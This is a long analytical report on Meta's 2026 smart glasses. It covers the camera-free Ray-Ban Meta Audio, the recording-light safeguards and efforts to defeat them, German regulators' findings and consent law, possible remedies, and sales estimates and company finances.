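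MacDonald (2026) reports in *Meta brings FDA-cleared hearing enhancement to its smart glasses* that hearing enhancement starts with a free trial, then costs $150 or requires a Meta One subscription. HearingTracker lists one plan, Meta One Premium, at $19.99 a month. If that is the plan people need, the subscription will cost more in total than the one-off payment from the eighth month on, so the $150 payment makes more sense for most people who want only the hearing feature. That is cheap for a hearing aid if they already own the right glasses, but Apple has offered a similar feature on its AirPods Pro earbuds since 2024 at no extra charge.

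Buyers should also check for limits on how long they can use Conversation Focus. According to reports HearingTracker cites, Meta began limiting it in July to three hours a month, or 15 hours for people with Meta One Premium. Even the higher limit is only about half an hour a day, far too little to replace a hearing aid.

TechRadar's *‘Glasses is the ideal form factor’* takes its title from a quotation about the hearing feature. The claim makes sense for people who already wear glasses all day and would be embarrassed by a hearing aid. But Meta promises nine hours of battery life from the Gen 3, and most people are awake for about 16. When the battery runs out in the evening, the wearer has to either keep the glasses on without hearing help or take them off to charge and see less well.

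### What the Audio model can and can't do

The Ray-Ban Meta Audio weighs 43 grams, slightly less than the camera models, and comes in two frame styles, Clubmaster and Burbank. It plays music, makes calls and lets the wearer talk to Meta's assistant. Its battery should last a third longer than the Gen 3's.

The Audio has no camera, so its assistant can use only sound. A wearer can ask how long to boil an egg, but can't look at a plant and ask what it is. The glasses can't read a menu or street sign in a foreign language, although spoken translation doesn't need a camera. To get help with a food label, the wearer would have to read it aloud.

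Most people can use a phone for these things instead, so they lose only some convenience, but blind people lose much more. In its account of Connect 2025, Meta said blind and partially sighted people were using the camera glasses to find things in a room and read food labels in shops. The Audio can't do either. In the same account, Meta said rehabilitation centres for blind American veterans were issuing the camera glasses.

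The Audio, which has no camera, also fits poorly with Meta's argument that AI glasses can help people more by seeing what they see. But many of the jobs Meta has in mind for Muse, such as booking Anna's dinner, don't require sight. Meta previewed Muse on its glasses at Connect, and if the agent becomes available on the Audio, Anna could make the whole booking by voice.

### Why Meta took the camera out

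Meta publicly explained its audio-only glasses, the Ray-Ban Meta Audio, in terms of how people use its glasses. Atallah (2026) reports in *Will Ray-Ban Meta’s new audio-only glasses be enough to ease privacy concerns?* that the Audio concentrates on the feature Meta says people use most. The explanation that the glasses are a response to privacy concerns comes mainly from journalists and analysts. Tom's Guide, for example, calls them "an attempt to allay privacy concerns" in the title of its *Ray-Ban Meta Audio hands-on*.

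Techsponential says Meta started work on the Audio well before the backlash, apparently to make its glasses lighter and cheaper. That is a good reason to believe Meta, at least about how the project began. But by September, Meta was facing lawsuits and bans over its cameras, and the head of its rival Even Realities had publicly criticised cameras on glasses. Meta stood to benefit from selling a pair without a camera, even if it didn't mention privacy.

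The claim about audio is also weaker than it sounds, because the feature people use most isn't always the one they would miss most. Someone who listens to podcasts every day and takes photos only on holiday might still refuse to buy glasses without a camera.

### Whether this answers the privacy objection

The Audio does answer the objection to cameras for anyone who wears it, because it has no camera. Nobody has to trust a recording light or a privacy setting. A man wearing a pair couldn't have filmed Dilara on her lunch break, and the glasses can't send a photo of a stranger to Meta's reviewers or supply pictures for face recognition.

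It also gives buyers a choice that Meta's Ray-Bans didn't offer before. Techsponential's analyst wears a pair with a camera, but mostly uses the glasses to listen to podcasts and make phone calls. He thinks taking the camera off some models might help. It could, because if people like him bought the Audio next time, fewer people would wear cameras in places like cafés and trains.

But not every sale of the Audio means one fewer camera. Suppose Anna had refused to buy any glasses that could film people, and now buys the Audio. She gets something she wanted, but her train has as many cameras as before and one more set of microphones.

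The microphones raise their own privacy problem. As with the camera models, Meta keeps a recording when the wearer speaks to the assistant, and human reviewers may hear it. If Anna asks for a reminder while the man beside her is giving his address over the phone, the recording may include it. He hasn't agreed to be recorded and probably doesn't know that her glasses are recording. New York's court ban also covers audio recording, so a lawyer who bought the Audio to avoid trouble would probably still have to leave it at the door.

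This is a problem, but a smaller one than the camera. Anyone can already record a conversation unnoticed with a phone in their pocket, so the Audio makes covert listening only a little easier.

The more serious problem is that other people can't easily tell whether a pair has a camera. Reviewers like the Audio partly because it looks like normal glasses. Someone close by could look for a lens in the frame, but they would have to know where to look, and Meta has just made that lens smaller. The shape of the frame doesn't help much either, because Meta sells so many styles.

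This is bad for considerate wearers as well as for bystanders. A person who chose the Audio out of respect for others may still get suspicious looks, and staff at a pub that bans smart glasses may still ask them to take their glasses off. A man filming women can now say that his glasses are the kind without a camera. Meta could help by giving the Audio an obvious mark that its camera models don't have, although someone could copy it.

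Prices may also lead people to choose glasses with a camera. Within the Ray-Ban range, the camera-free Audio costs $100 less than the Gen 3. But Meta's cheapest glasses overall are the Adventurer, which have a camera and now start at $249 instead of $299. A student who only wants music and calls, and has no strong views on privacy, therefore has a good reason to buy a pair with a camera.

Meta made little effort to improve privacy on the new camera Ray-Bans. Tom's Guide mentions the "same privacy controls" in the title of its *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses* article, and Pero lists the "same old can of worms privacy-wise" among the drawbacks. Techsponential suggests that when a wearer asks about something in view, Meta could use the picture only to answer the question, without letting a human see it or training AI on it. The firm says Apple takes this approach with the new summary tools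 on its watch. The change would keep contractors from reviewing people's private moments, but it wouldn't stop a wearer from filming someone and posting the video.

The Audio suits people who don't want to wear a camera on their face, but it does little for a woman who doesn't want strangers to film her, because a man who wants to film her will buy the pair with a camera.

### What reviewers and buyers prefer

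Reviewers have been kinder to the Audio than to the Gen 3. In *Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses review*, published on 13 October, the day the Audio came out, Bell (2026) praised its "solid audio and way better battery life" and called the combination of these with a normal look "a win for everyone". She was much less enthusiastic about the Gen 3 five weeks later. Tom's Guide found the Audio expensive when it tried a pair at the launch. After a longer test, it said in the title of *I've been testing Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses for 72 hours* that dropping the camera was "the absolute right call".

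The Gen 3 has been praised too. The title of TechRadar's *I tried Meta’s new Ray-Ban Gen 3* calls it "cooler, leaner, smarter", but adds that privacy questions may linger. The reviews probably differ largely because of expectations. The Gen 3 costs more than a very similar pair, while the Audio costs less and lasts longer than any other new Ray-Ban from Meta. Reviewers are also judging the glasses mainly as wearers. "A win for everyone" fairly summarizes the wearer's experience, but the people nearby benefit only if the Audio is worn instead of glasses with a camera.

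Whether it does is still unknown. Meta doesn't appear to have published separate sales figures for the Audio and the Gen 3, and the Audio had been on sale for less than eight weeks by early December. In September, Techsponential wrote that sales of Ray-Ban Meta glasses had increased despite the backlash, but every pair on sale then still had a camera. Many people were therefore willing to buy a pair with a camera, but those sales don't show how many of them wanted it. The Christmas season will be the first good test, and the most useful figure would be the share of Audio buyers who would otherwise have bought a pair with a camera.

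## Whether Meta's safeguards protect the people being filmed

People near a wearer depend mainly on a small white light to tell them when the glasses' camera is on. In the summer of 2026, Meta made that light much harder to disable. The bigger weakness is that people often don't notice the light even when it works. On at least one generation of the glasses, the light also stays off when the wearer asks the AI assistant about something in view.

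### How the recording light works

Meta calls the light on the front of the frame the capture LED. The company says the light blinks briefly when the wearer takes a photo and throughout a video, and that the wearer can't switch it off. If the glasses detect that something is covering the light, they prompt the wearer to clear it and won't take photos or videos until the wearer does.

Meta promises that the light blinks when the wearer captures something "for your gallery", but a picture that the glasses take to answer a question doesn't go into the gallery. The data protection authority in Hamburg, which is responsible for Meta's services in Germany, took a pair of the glasses apart and published a 53-page report on 10 September 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that when the wearer asks such a question, the light glows only dimly on the first generation of Ray-Ban Metas and doesn't come on for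 the second.

If a man wearing second-generation glasses sits opposite Anna on a train and asks his assistant about the view behind her, the glasses could send Meta a picture that includes her without showing a light. She can conclude from the unlit light only that he isn't saving a photo for himself. Meta says it blurs faces in these pictures, but its contractors may look at them, so the light stays off in the case where a bystander has most reason to worry about Meta itself.

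Meta has explained why it chose a white light, but doesn't seem to have explained why it relies on a signal instead of consent. It says it considered many options and white offered "the best combination of visibility and experience". People also know such lights from laptops and older video cameras. The glasses make a shutter sound that the wearer can hear, but Meta says making it carry isn't practical.

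A recording light is practical because it works automatically and still lets the wearer take a quick photo of a child's first steps. Asking everyone in view on a busy station platform would take too long for a quick photo, and the glasses couldn't tell whether people had agreed. But the light relies mostly on the people being filmed to object. Meta advises wearers to stop recording if anyone would rather they didn't, so a person who objects has to notice the light, understand it and speak up, by which time the camera has already recorded them.

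### Whether people can still defeat the light

In October 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a database of AI incidents, recorded that people were modifying the glasses to film without the recording light on and selling them (*Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Hacked for Covert Surveillance*). Techwalla's *Ray-Ban Meta Recording Light Removal* reports that by June 2026 the journalist Joanna Stern had found listings for the modification in 30 US states. She had her own pair modified and confirmed that it could record without anyone nearby noticing. Some sellers reported eight or nine inquiries a day.

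Not every inquiry leads to a sale, and modified pairs are surely a tiny share of the millions that Meta has sold. But anyone who pays to disable the light probably has a reason to hide that they're recording, so even a small number of these buyers could do a lot of harm.

Meta responded with two updates.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Which glasses have it | What outsiders have found |
|---|---|---|---|
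| Original check | Recording when something already covers the light | Meta's second generation of glasses and later | Hamburg found ways round it |
| Update announced on 7 July 2026 | Recording after someone has damaged or destroyed the light | Ray-Ban Meta, Oakley Meta and Meta's own-brand glasses | No published test that stands out |
| Update announced on 27 August 2026 | Covering the light after recording has started | Meta's camera glasses, in stages | An independent test found that it works |

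Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update* reports that the July update is mandatory, which matters because the people it is meant to stop are the most likely to refuse it. "Second generation" in the table appears to mean the 2023 model that shops call the Gen 1. Hamburg found the original check on that model, which suggests that Meta counts the Ray-Ban Stories of 2021 as its first generation.

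The August update fixed a problem that Meta was supposed to have fixed earlier. Techwalla reports that a January 2025 patch should have stopped a recording when someone covered the light partway through. But when Hamburg tested the glasses, they checked the light only when recording began. Either the first patch didn't work or it didn't reach every model, which is a good reason for outsiders to test Meta's claims about the light.

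TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*, published on the day of the keynote, reports an independent finding that, with the August update, the glasses no longer record if the light is covered at any time. Hamburg had also found that some coverings could hide the light without setting off the original check, but its tests ran from autumn 2025 to spring 2026, so they almost certainly describe the older software. The independent finding is good evidence that ordinary tricks now fail, though nobody can test every possible covering.

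A journalist with a modified pair, as Stern had, could easily test the July update by installing it and checking whether the camera still worked. Meta instead offers indirect evidence. It told CBS News that companies selling the modification "have shut down because the camera now deactivates". That would make sense if the update works, since customers wouldn't pay for a modification that disables their camera. But the claim comes from Meta, and a seller who no longer advertises may still be in business.

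Meta also removes the sellers' advertisements, bans accounts and says it takes legal action, including against businesses that don't use its platforms. Meta's Andrew Bosworth called the effort "a cat and mouse game", Quartz reports. He is probably right, but Meta has a large advantage because it can update every connected pair at once, while each seller has to find a new trick and apply it by hand. People with enough skill may still find one, but casual customers will have a much harder time than in June.

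### Whether people notice the light when it works

The updates help only if people notice the recording light, because a man who wants to film women secretly doesn't need to disable a light they won't notice. Two German authorities disagree about whether people notice it.

The Hamburg authority found the light hard to see in many surroundings, especially outdoors and in sunshine. Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, reports that usually only people very close to the glasses and looking at them almost head-on could recognise a recording. The second generation did somewhat better than the first because its light switches between off and bright during a video, instead of between dim and bright.

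The Federal Network Agency, which can ban disguised recording devices in Germany, reached the opposite conclusion. It told the news site Correctiv that it had inspected several models from various distances and in different lighting, and that even from five metres away a bystander could clearly tell that a wearer was recording them. Nicolaus (2026), in *Debatte um Smart Glasses*, adds that the agency would not show its records of the inspection and has no plans to publish them.

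Hamburg published much more, but Nicolaus notes that its report doesn't state the distances and angles from which it judged the light, so nobody can repeat either test exactly. The results may differ because the agency worked mostly indoors or because its inspectors knew where to look, but that is a guess. Hamburg's account deserves somewhat more weight because outsiders can read it and because other observers describe the same weakness in daylight.

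*Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts*, a 2025 academic paper, analysed YouTube videos about wearable devices. Users in the videos said the Ray-Ban Meta light was difficult to notice by day and more visible at night. One liked "how sneaky" the glasses are. People who make videos about gadgets aren't typical, but they are familiar with the light, so strangers would probably be less likely to notice it.

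Tom's Guide's *This is the blink-and-you'll-miss-it sign that Meta glasses are recording*, however, found the recording light bright enough to notice even in daylight, though harder to spot without looking directly at the glasses. Meta also says it did "significant testing" to make the light visible during the day, but gives no figures. A reviewer or an engineer who is checking the light is more likely to notice it than a woman on her lunch break who is wondering why a stranger is talking to her.

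*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of tensions between wearers and bystanders, argues that all such lights work only if the people nearby stay constantly alert, and that they fail anyone who is distracted, facing away or unable to see them well. A blind person sitting next to a wearer gets no warning. A brighter light would be easier to see in sunshine but would not solve these problems.

Other research deals with slightly different questions. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, a survey of the field from November 2026, includes a diary study in which researchers followed wearers of camera glasses for two weeks, then interviewed them about how they handle filming around others. It also includes a design with a visible indicator. The developers tested it with 12 people, then showed it on video to 150 more to see whether they found it acceptable. Finding an indicator acceptable in a video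 doesn't mean someone would notice it on the street.

None of these studies measured how many strangers notice Meta's current light. Hamburg's report covered the first two generations and came out two weeks before Meta launched the third. A simple experiment could test this. A wearer could ask 200 people for directions while filming half of them, and a colleague could then ask each person whether they had noticed anything about the glasses and what they thought it meant. The researchers would tell everyone about the filming and delete the video of anybody who objected. Meta's case would look strong if 90 of the 100 people on camera had noticed the light and understood it, but if only ten had, the tampering updates would hardly matter.

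The known incidents suggest that few people notice the light and understand it, though they are a biased sample because people who do can walk away. In the videos the BBC found, men filmed women face to face at close range, conditions in which even Hamburg thinks the light is visible. Yet many of the women didn't know about the camera. Some of the men may have disabled the light. Otherwise, the women either didn't see it or didn't know what it meant.

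### Why seeing the light isn't consent

The Hamburg authority considers the light inadequate even when people see it. Under the GDPR, people can consent only if they know what they are agreeing to. The authority relied on a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court about body cameras at a Swedish transit authority. According to PPC Land, the court held that people must learn the essential facts, such as who is filming and why, at the moment of recording. A blinking light doesn't give them these facts or show whether the picture will go to Meta or help train its AI.

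The authority found that the light alone doesn't sufficiently inform the people concerned (quoted in Reuter, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*). It therefore wants wearers to do more, for example by telling people or wearing a pictogram. It concludes that without such steps, filming people outside the wearer's close friends and family will rarely be lawful.

The authority treats the wearer as the person in charge of the data, which puts much of the legal responsibility on the wearer. If the wearer hasn't opted out of AI training, the authority holds the wearer and Meta jointly responsible, and it sees no realistic legal basis for training on data about uninvolved strangers. For example, a tourist who hasn't opted out and asks her glasses about a cathedral could share legal responsibility with Meta for data about the people standing in front of it.

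The law firm Noerr disagrees with this strict approach. In *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, it argues that the GDPR's household exemption covers purely private use of modern cameras. The authority replies that the exemption is narrow, covering a grandparent who films a birthday party but not a commuter whose assistant analyses the people on the train, or someone who posts a video on Instagram. Courts have already agreed with the authority about posting videos. The commuter's case is harder, and a court will probably have to decide it.

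### What Meta changed in its message

When Meta released the August update, it started an awareness campaign to explain what the light on the glasses means, Outlook Business reports. The campaign could protect people, because the light only warns those who know what it is for. But it would have to reach people who have no interest in buying the glasses, and they have the least reason to pay attention to Meta.

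On its privacy page, Meta tells wearers to show others how the recording light works and to turn the glasses off in places like a doctor's office, a locker room or a school. This is good advice, but it mostly reaches people who are already considerate.

Meta says on that page that the glasses are active only on the wearer's command, and Hamburg's tests largely support this. The phrase that wakes the assistant worked almost exclusively when the wearer said it, and the glasses rarely started by accident, though words like "metamorphosis" could set them off. Meta also promises "a light you can't miss", which is very hard to defend after Hamburg's findings. The slogan could even do harm if people believe it, because they may take the absence of a visible light as proof that no one is filming.

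When Meta relaunched its AI in September, it also talked about privacy, but mostly that of its own users, for example with Muse's planned encryption. Meta is preparing a system called Private Processing for the glasses. If it keeps the company and its contractors from seeing the pictures people ask about, it will help Anna on the train as well as the man opposite her, but not anyone whose picture he saves and posts.

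So far, the two updates stop certain people from hiding the light on the glasses, and the campaign teaches people to look for it. Neither makes the light easier to see or turns it on when the wearer asks the assistant a question.

Critics have given Meta some credit for the updates but much less for its messaging. TechRadar accepts that the August update works but concludes that Meta "hasn't completely solved" the problem behind the glasses' nickname. Constantin discussed the July update alongside Meta's tests of "super-sensing" glasses, which might record with the light off. Meta's promise about the gallery would technically allow this, because the wearer wouldn't get the recordings. Considering such a product makes it harder for Meta to persuade people to trust the light.

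Techsponential argues on commercial grounds in *Meta Connect 2026* that Meta needs people who receive the glasses as a gift to be "delighted", not "horrified". It attributes the company's "reputational debt" to bad behaviour by users and to Meta's own lapses. It advises Meta to explain fully how the glasses handle data and to ensure that they can't record when nobody is wearing them, that they can't record without notice, and that neither Meta nor its contractors can view the footage. Meta can't honestly promise the last two while the second generation takes pictures for the assistant with the light off and contractors review some of them.

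### What else could protect people

Venue bans are the quickest remedy, and courts and pubs already use them, but they also affect people who need the camera. Techwalla's *Meta Smart Glasses for Blind People Face Serious Privacy Tradeoffs* describes Noah Currier, a quadriplegic veteran who used a voice command to take the first photo of his newborn baby. The story comes from Meta's promotion, but the need is real. Hamburg sensibly suggests that a visually impaired wearer's interest may outweigh a bystander's, depending on the case. Pub staff could apply a simpler version by letting disabled people keep their glasses on.

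Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, has gone further and said an outright ban could be possible, according to UC Today's *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe*. Noerr warns that Germany could become an outlier in Europe and compares the debate to the one over Google Street View. A ban on wearing the glasses in public would also be as hard to enforce as a pub's ban. A ban on sales would be easier, but it would take away a product that most owners use harmlessly.

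A louder signal is a more modest idea. Meta objects that people can't hear a sound at a distance, but the women in the BBC's cases were within arm's reach. A click or a repeated tone would also reach people who are blind or looking the other way. It would work badly in a noisy bar, and owners would hate it at a wedding or a concert. A short sound at the start of each video seems a reasonable compromise. Meta could also make the light blink when the wearer asks the assistant a question. The most serious objection is Meta's own argument about super-sensing, that people stop noticing a light that blinks too often. That is a fair worry if the glasses record all day, but much less so if the wearer asks a question every hour or two.

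Researchers have tried letting bystanders signal to the camera that they want to be left out. The survey describes BystandARIA, in which a person's LED sends a coded message to Meta's Aria research glasses, and software starts or stops blurring that person's face in response. *BLINDSPOT* (2025) also proposes a way for bystanders to signal their wishes to cameras. Such systems would give people a choice, which Meta's light doesn't. But they work only if manufacturers build cameras that respond to these signals, and it seems unfair to expect a woman to carry a device so that strangers won't film her.

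Limits on face recognition deal with a different harm. The American Civil Liberties Union and 75 other organisations asked Meta to abandon its plans for the feature, Quartz reports. In *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code from Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*, EFF calls for privacy laws that let ordinary people sue companies over their biometric data. Hamburg found no working face recognition in its tests, but it found empty database tables with names like "face_group". So a legal limit would be easiest to introduce now, before customers depend on the feature. The limit wouldn't stop the filming, and someone with a video could still put a frame from it into another company's face search. Blind people might also lose a useful way to recognise their friends.

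The most promising remedy is a legal duty on the manufacturer, because one company can change millions of pairs, while regulators can't follow every wearer. HateAid wants binding rules for "Safety by Design" as well as a ban on sales. According to Notebookcheck, the group wants indicators that bystanders can notice and nobody can tamper with. No device is tamper-proof, so a workable rule would need a standard that engineers can test, such as the share of people who must notice the light from two metres away in full sun.

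German law already contains part of this duty. It bans devices that look like everyday objects and are meant for secret recording, and sellers can face up to two years in prison. In 2017 the Federal Network Agency used such a ban against Cayla, a talking doll. It won't act against Meta's glasses because it thinks people can see the light. The glasses' legality in Germany may therefore depend on the experiment that nobody has published.

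Pressure from regulators has improved the light before. Within weeks of the Ray-Ban Stories' release in 2021, the Irish and Italian data protection authorities questioned whether the small LED was enough (Lewis Silkin, 2021). Meta later made it wider. Hamburg has criticized the current design in more detail than they did, giving Meta two specific things to fix: how bright the light is outdoors and whether it comes on for the assistant.

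## Whether buyers and investors support the bet

People kept buying Meta's glasses in the first half of 2026 despite complaints about filming, but sales grew more slowly over the summer. Demand for its VR headsets is falling. Investors liked the first results Meta published after Connect, though for reasons that had little to do with the glasses or headsets.

### How many glasses Meta sells

Meta rarely publishes unit sales, so most of the figures are estimates by research firms. The estimates differ, but they agree that the market grew fast and that Meta dominates it. *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (Tang, 2026) gives Counterpoint Research's estimate of this growth. *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026) reports that Meta made 94% of the glasses without a display, which were 96% of the total. Multiplying the two gives Meta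 at least 90% of the market.

Another firm, Omdia, puts Meta's share at a little over 80%, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1* (2026). IDC reported very fast growth in the first quarter (Ubrani, *Smart Glasses Surge*, 2026). For the second quarter, it reported much slower growth and China's first decline, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). IDC's categories for the two quarters may not cover the same products, so growth may not have slowed as sharply as the figures suggest.

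| Firm | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | January to June | AI glasses shipped | Up 263% on a year earlier |
| Omdia | January to June | AI glasses shipped | 4.2 million, up 127%; Meta 3.4 million |
| IDC | January to March | Smart glasses | Up 167% |
| IDC | April to June | Smart eyewear | 3.5 million, up 35% |
| EssilorLuxottica | July to September | Its revenue from wearables | €486 million, up 20% |

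The firms' estimates differ widely. Meta sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025. Counterpoint found that shipments of glasses without a display in the first half of 2026 were 258% higher than in the first half of 2025 and 22% higher than in the second, which makes them about 91% of the total for 2025. The same share of Meta's 7 million would be about 6.4 million pairs, nearly twice Omdia's figure. Shipments and sales always differ a little because shops hold stock, but that is unlikely to explain such a big gap. Meta clearly leads, but its market may have slightly more than doubled in a year or more than tripled.

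### Whether the backlash shows in sales

The 22% rise is good news for Meta because the earlier half-year included Christmas. It also came in the same half-year that the BBC exposed the covert videos, in January, and the Swedish newspapers published the contractors' accounts, in February. The day before the keynote, Schoon (2026) concluded in *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular* that the backlash hadn't put people off. But some of the increase may just be shops stocking up on the own-brand glasses that Meta launched in June.

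Much of the backlash came after June, however. New York's courts banned smart glasses in July, and British pubs and theatres were banning them by August. EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026), its first results to cover those months, reports 20% growth in wearables (AI glasses and the Nuance Audio hearing glasses) from July to September. Sales of the Meta glasses grew more slowly than earlier in the year, according to *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report published by KSL. In North America, wearables grew by less than 10%, according to ABC Bourse's *EssilorLuxottica ralentit moins que prévu au 3e trimestre* (2026).

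The complaints have surely put off some buyers. But if sales grew by less than 10% in North America and by 20% worldwide, they must have grown by more than 20% elsewhere, and Europe has had its own bans and lawsuits. The slower American growth is more likely due mainly to high sales a year earlier, as EssilorLuxottica says. Some Americans may also have waited for the new Ray-Bans, which went on sale only a week before the quarter ended.

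Sales figures also include glasses that their owners have stopped wearing, such as those of Danielle, the travel host. Meta would need to publish how many owners use their glasses each week to show whether many others have stopped too.

New rules could affect sales more than embarrassment has so far. Norway's government said in October that it would propose a temporary ban on camera glasses in places such as parks, beaches, schools and museums, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Such a ban would make the glasses much less appealing to people buying them for a holiday.

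### Reality Labs and the turn from the metaverse

At Connect, Zuckerberg acknowledged he had expected VR and the metaverse to reach a mass market before AI did. He now thinks AI "will be much bigger and more important", according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of an article in the newsletter Platformer. Meta has therefore shifted its focus to devices for personal superintelligence.

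Meta had been cutting back on VR for months by then. It had closed three VR studios, and SiliconANGLE reported in January that Meta would stop selling Quest headsets to businesses. The timing of that decision looks unlucky, because Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) describes demand from businesses and governments as resilient, while consumers are buying fewer headsets. Worldwide shipments of VR headsets fell 18% year over year in the second quarter, partly because Meta had raised its prices as memory chips became more expensive.

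Meta's budget seems to contradict Wheatley's view that the new VR glasses are a revival of Zuckerberg's metaverse ambitions. Reality Labs lost $4.13 billion between July and September on revenue of $443 million, Output Lag reports, so it spent about $10 for every dollar it took in. Revenue fell by 6% because Quest sales dropped by more than glasses sales grew. Meta expects the division to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, and to move towards profit after that.

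The smaller loss comes mainly from Meta moving money to AI, so it isn't evidence that more people want the devices.

The Platformer summary puts the division's losses since 2021 at more than $85 billion, while TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) puts them closer to $88 billion. Both counts predate the third-quarter results, which bring the total to around $90 billion.

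Meta also has to share the income from its most successful device. Its partner EssilorLuxottica took in €486 million from wearables, about $545 million at October exchange rates, which is more than Reality Labs took in from everything it sells. The two companies may both count revenue from some of the same pairs, and EssilorLuxottica's figure includes a little from its hearing glasses, but EssilorLuxottica still seems to get a large part of what people pay for Ray-Ban Metas.

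Doubters can reasonably ask why Zuckerberg's forecast about AI devices should be better than his metaverse forecast. An optimist could answer that Zuckerberg noticed his mistake and that the division behind the metaverse also produced the glasses, which do sell. That is a fair defence of the glasses but a weaker one of the plan to put an agent on them, because millions of people bought their pairs for music, calls and photos before Muse existed.

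### The much larger bet on AI

Capital spending is what a company pays for things it will use for years, which for Meta are now mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Meta has raised its 2026 spending plan several times. It began the year expecting to spend $115–135 billion (Meta, 2026). *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the range was $130–145 billion by July and that Meta raised the lower end to $135 billion in October.

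Even the bottom of that range is about one and a half times everything Reality Labs has lost since 2021. Unlike those losses, the new spending pays for data centres that Meta can use for years, for advertising as well as for Muse. But the spending is high even for Meta. According to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion in cash in the third quarter, and it put $34.9 billion into capital spending. That left free cash flow at minus $2.1 billion, compared with plus $10.6 billion a year earlier.

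Gerut reports that Meta will create a new class of shares to help pay for AI, and that investors still want to know how the spending will earn them a return.

Muse could help pay for Meta's spending on equipment, but it would have to become far bigger. If each of its roughly 10 million accounts in the US and Canada brought in $300 a year, about what Zuckerberg says Meta's other apps earn per user, the total would be $3 billion. If the equipment Meta buys in 2026 costs $140 billion and lasts five years, it costs $28 billion a year. Muse would need more than 90 million users at $300 each to cover that, not counting electricity and staff. Advertising can cover part of the cost because it uses the same kind of equipment, but Meta still needs either a very large number of Muse users or a lot of extra advertising.

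### What the share price can show

Meta's shares rose by more than 5% in after-hours trading on 21 October, after it published its results. Gerut attributes the rise to revenue growth and the progress of Meta's new AI tools. Muse had 10 million accounts, and Meta had released a new model, Muse Wonder, a week earlier. The news about devices was worse, as revenue at Reality Labs fell and Meta planned to spend less there. So if any of the products shown at Connect helped the shares that evening, it was probably Muse. Some investors may also have been pleased that Meta was spending less on devices.

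Changes in Meta's share price in September are hard to attribute to either Muse or the devices, because any of five events could have caused them. Muse came out on the 8th, Amodei called for a slowdown on the 12th, Zuckerberg replied on the 15th, the keynote was on the 23rd, and Zuckerberg signed the White House accord on the 29th.

Even a clear rise in Meta's share price after the keynote would be weak evidence that people want the products. The price depends on what investors expect the whole company to earn, and Reality Labs brings in about 0.7% of Meta's revenue, so advertising could raise the price even in a quarter when nobody bought any glasses. In the third quarter, Meta's total revenue exceeded analysts' forecasts by $1.3 billion, almost three times Reality Labs' sales.

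Investors also looked past a lot of bad news on 21 October. Meta reported that operating profit had fallen from $20.5 billion to $13 billion because of a charge of about $10 billion for a settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young users. Hours earlier, a judge in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Meta plans to appeal.

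EssilorLuxottica's shares rose about 14% on the same day, on course for their best day since 2008. They rose because ordinary eyewear had sold well, even though the growth of the company's Meta glasses had just slowed. Wearables make up about 6.5% of its revenue, so its shares are a better guide than Meta's to how the glasses are doing, but still not a good one. Before that day, EssilorLuxottica's shares had nearly halved in a year, which analysts told Reuters was partly due to worries about privacy and smart glasses sales.

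### The competition in December 2026

Meta won its large market share before Google, Samsung or Apple had AI glasses on sale, so the share is weak evidence that buyers will prefer Meta's glasses when they have more choice.

Google is the most immediate threat. As of late October, it was due to launch glasses with its Gemini AI by the end of 2026. Samsung is working with Google on glasses that run Android XR, the Google system that Xreal's Aura also uses. Even if Google launches on schedule, it would have little of the Christmas season left to sell in, so Meta's holiday sales will be a poor guide to how Meta copes with a strong rival.

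Google has an advantage that Meta can't easily copy. If Anna keeps her email and calendar with Google and has an Android phone, glasses from Google could use all of them, while with Meta's glasses she would have to connect each account to Muse. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* makes a similar point about Google's and Apple's ties to the other products people use. Meta's advantages are its head start, its range of styles and EssilorLuxottica's shops.

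Herrera notes that Apple has announced nothing but is reportedly working on smart glasses and on AirPods with cameras. Smaller companies already sell glasses, including Even Realities, whose glasses have no camera, and Chinese firms such as RayNeo, whose glasses have displays. Glasses with displays are a small part of the market, but Counterpoint found that shipments of augmented reality glasses grew 449% in a year. Meta's 94% share doesn't include these.

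Meta's lead in VR and AR headsets has already shrunk. Its share fell from 72% to 54% in the year to June 2026, although it remained far ahead of every rival.

Competition could also help Meta if Google's advertising makes more people want AI glasses. But more glasses in public would mean more cameras, which could lead to strict rules for every brand.

### Figures to watch in 2027

Several figures due over the next year will be better evidence than the share price. The thresholds below are rough judgements.

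| Figure | Would count for the bet | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| EssilorLuxottica's wearables revenue for October to December | Growth of 20% or more over a very strong Christmas in 2025 | Growth below 10% worldwide |
| Meta's share of AI glasses once Google's are on sale | Above 70% in a growing market | A falling share and fewer pairs sold |
| Reality Labs' results | A loss of about $15 billion or less, with rising revenue | A smaller loss only because of cuts, with falling revenue |
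| Sales of the VR glasses | Steady sales after the first few months | A delay, or big discounts by Christmas |
| Muse's income from commissions and subscriptions | Billions of dollars a year | Many more accounts but few purchases |
| Meta's free cash flow | Positive again without deep cuts to AI spending | Negative for several more quarters |

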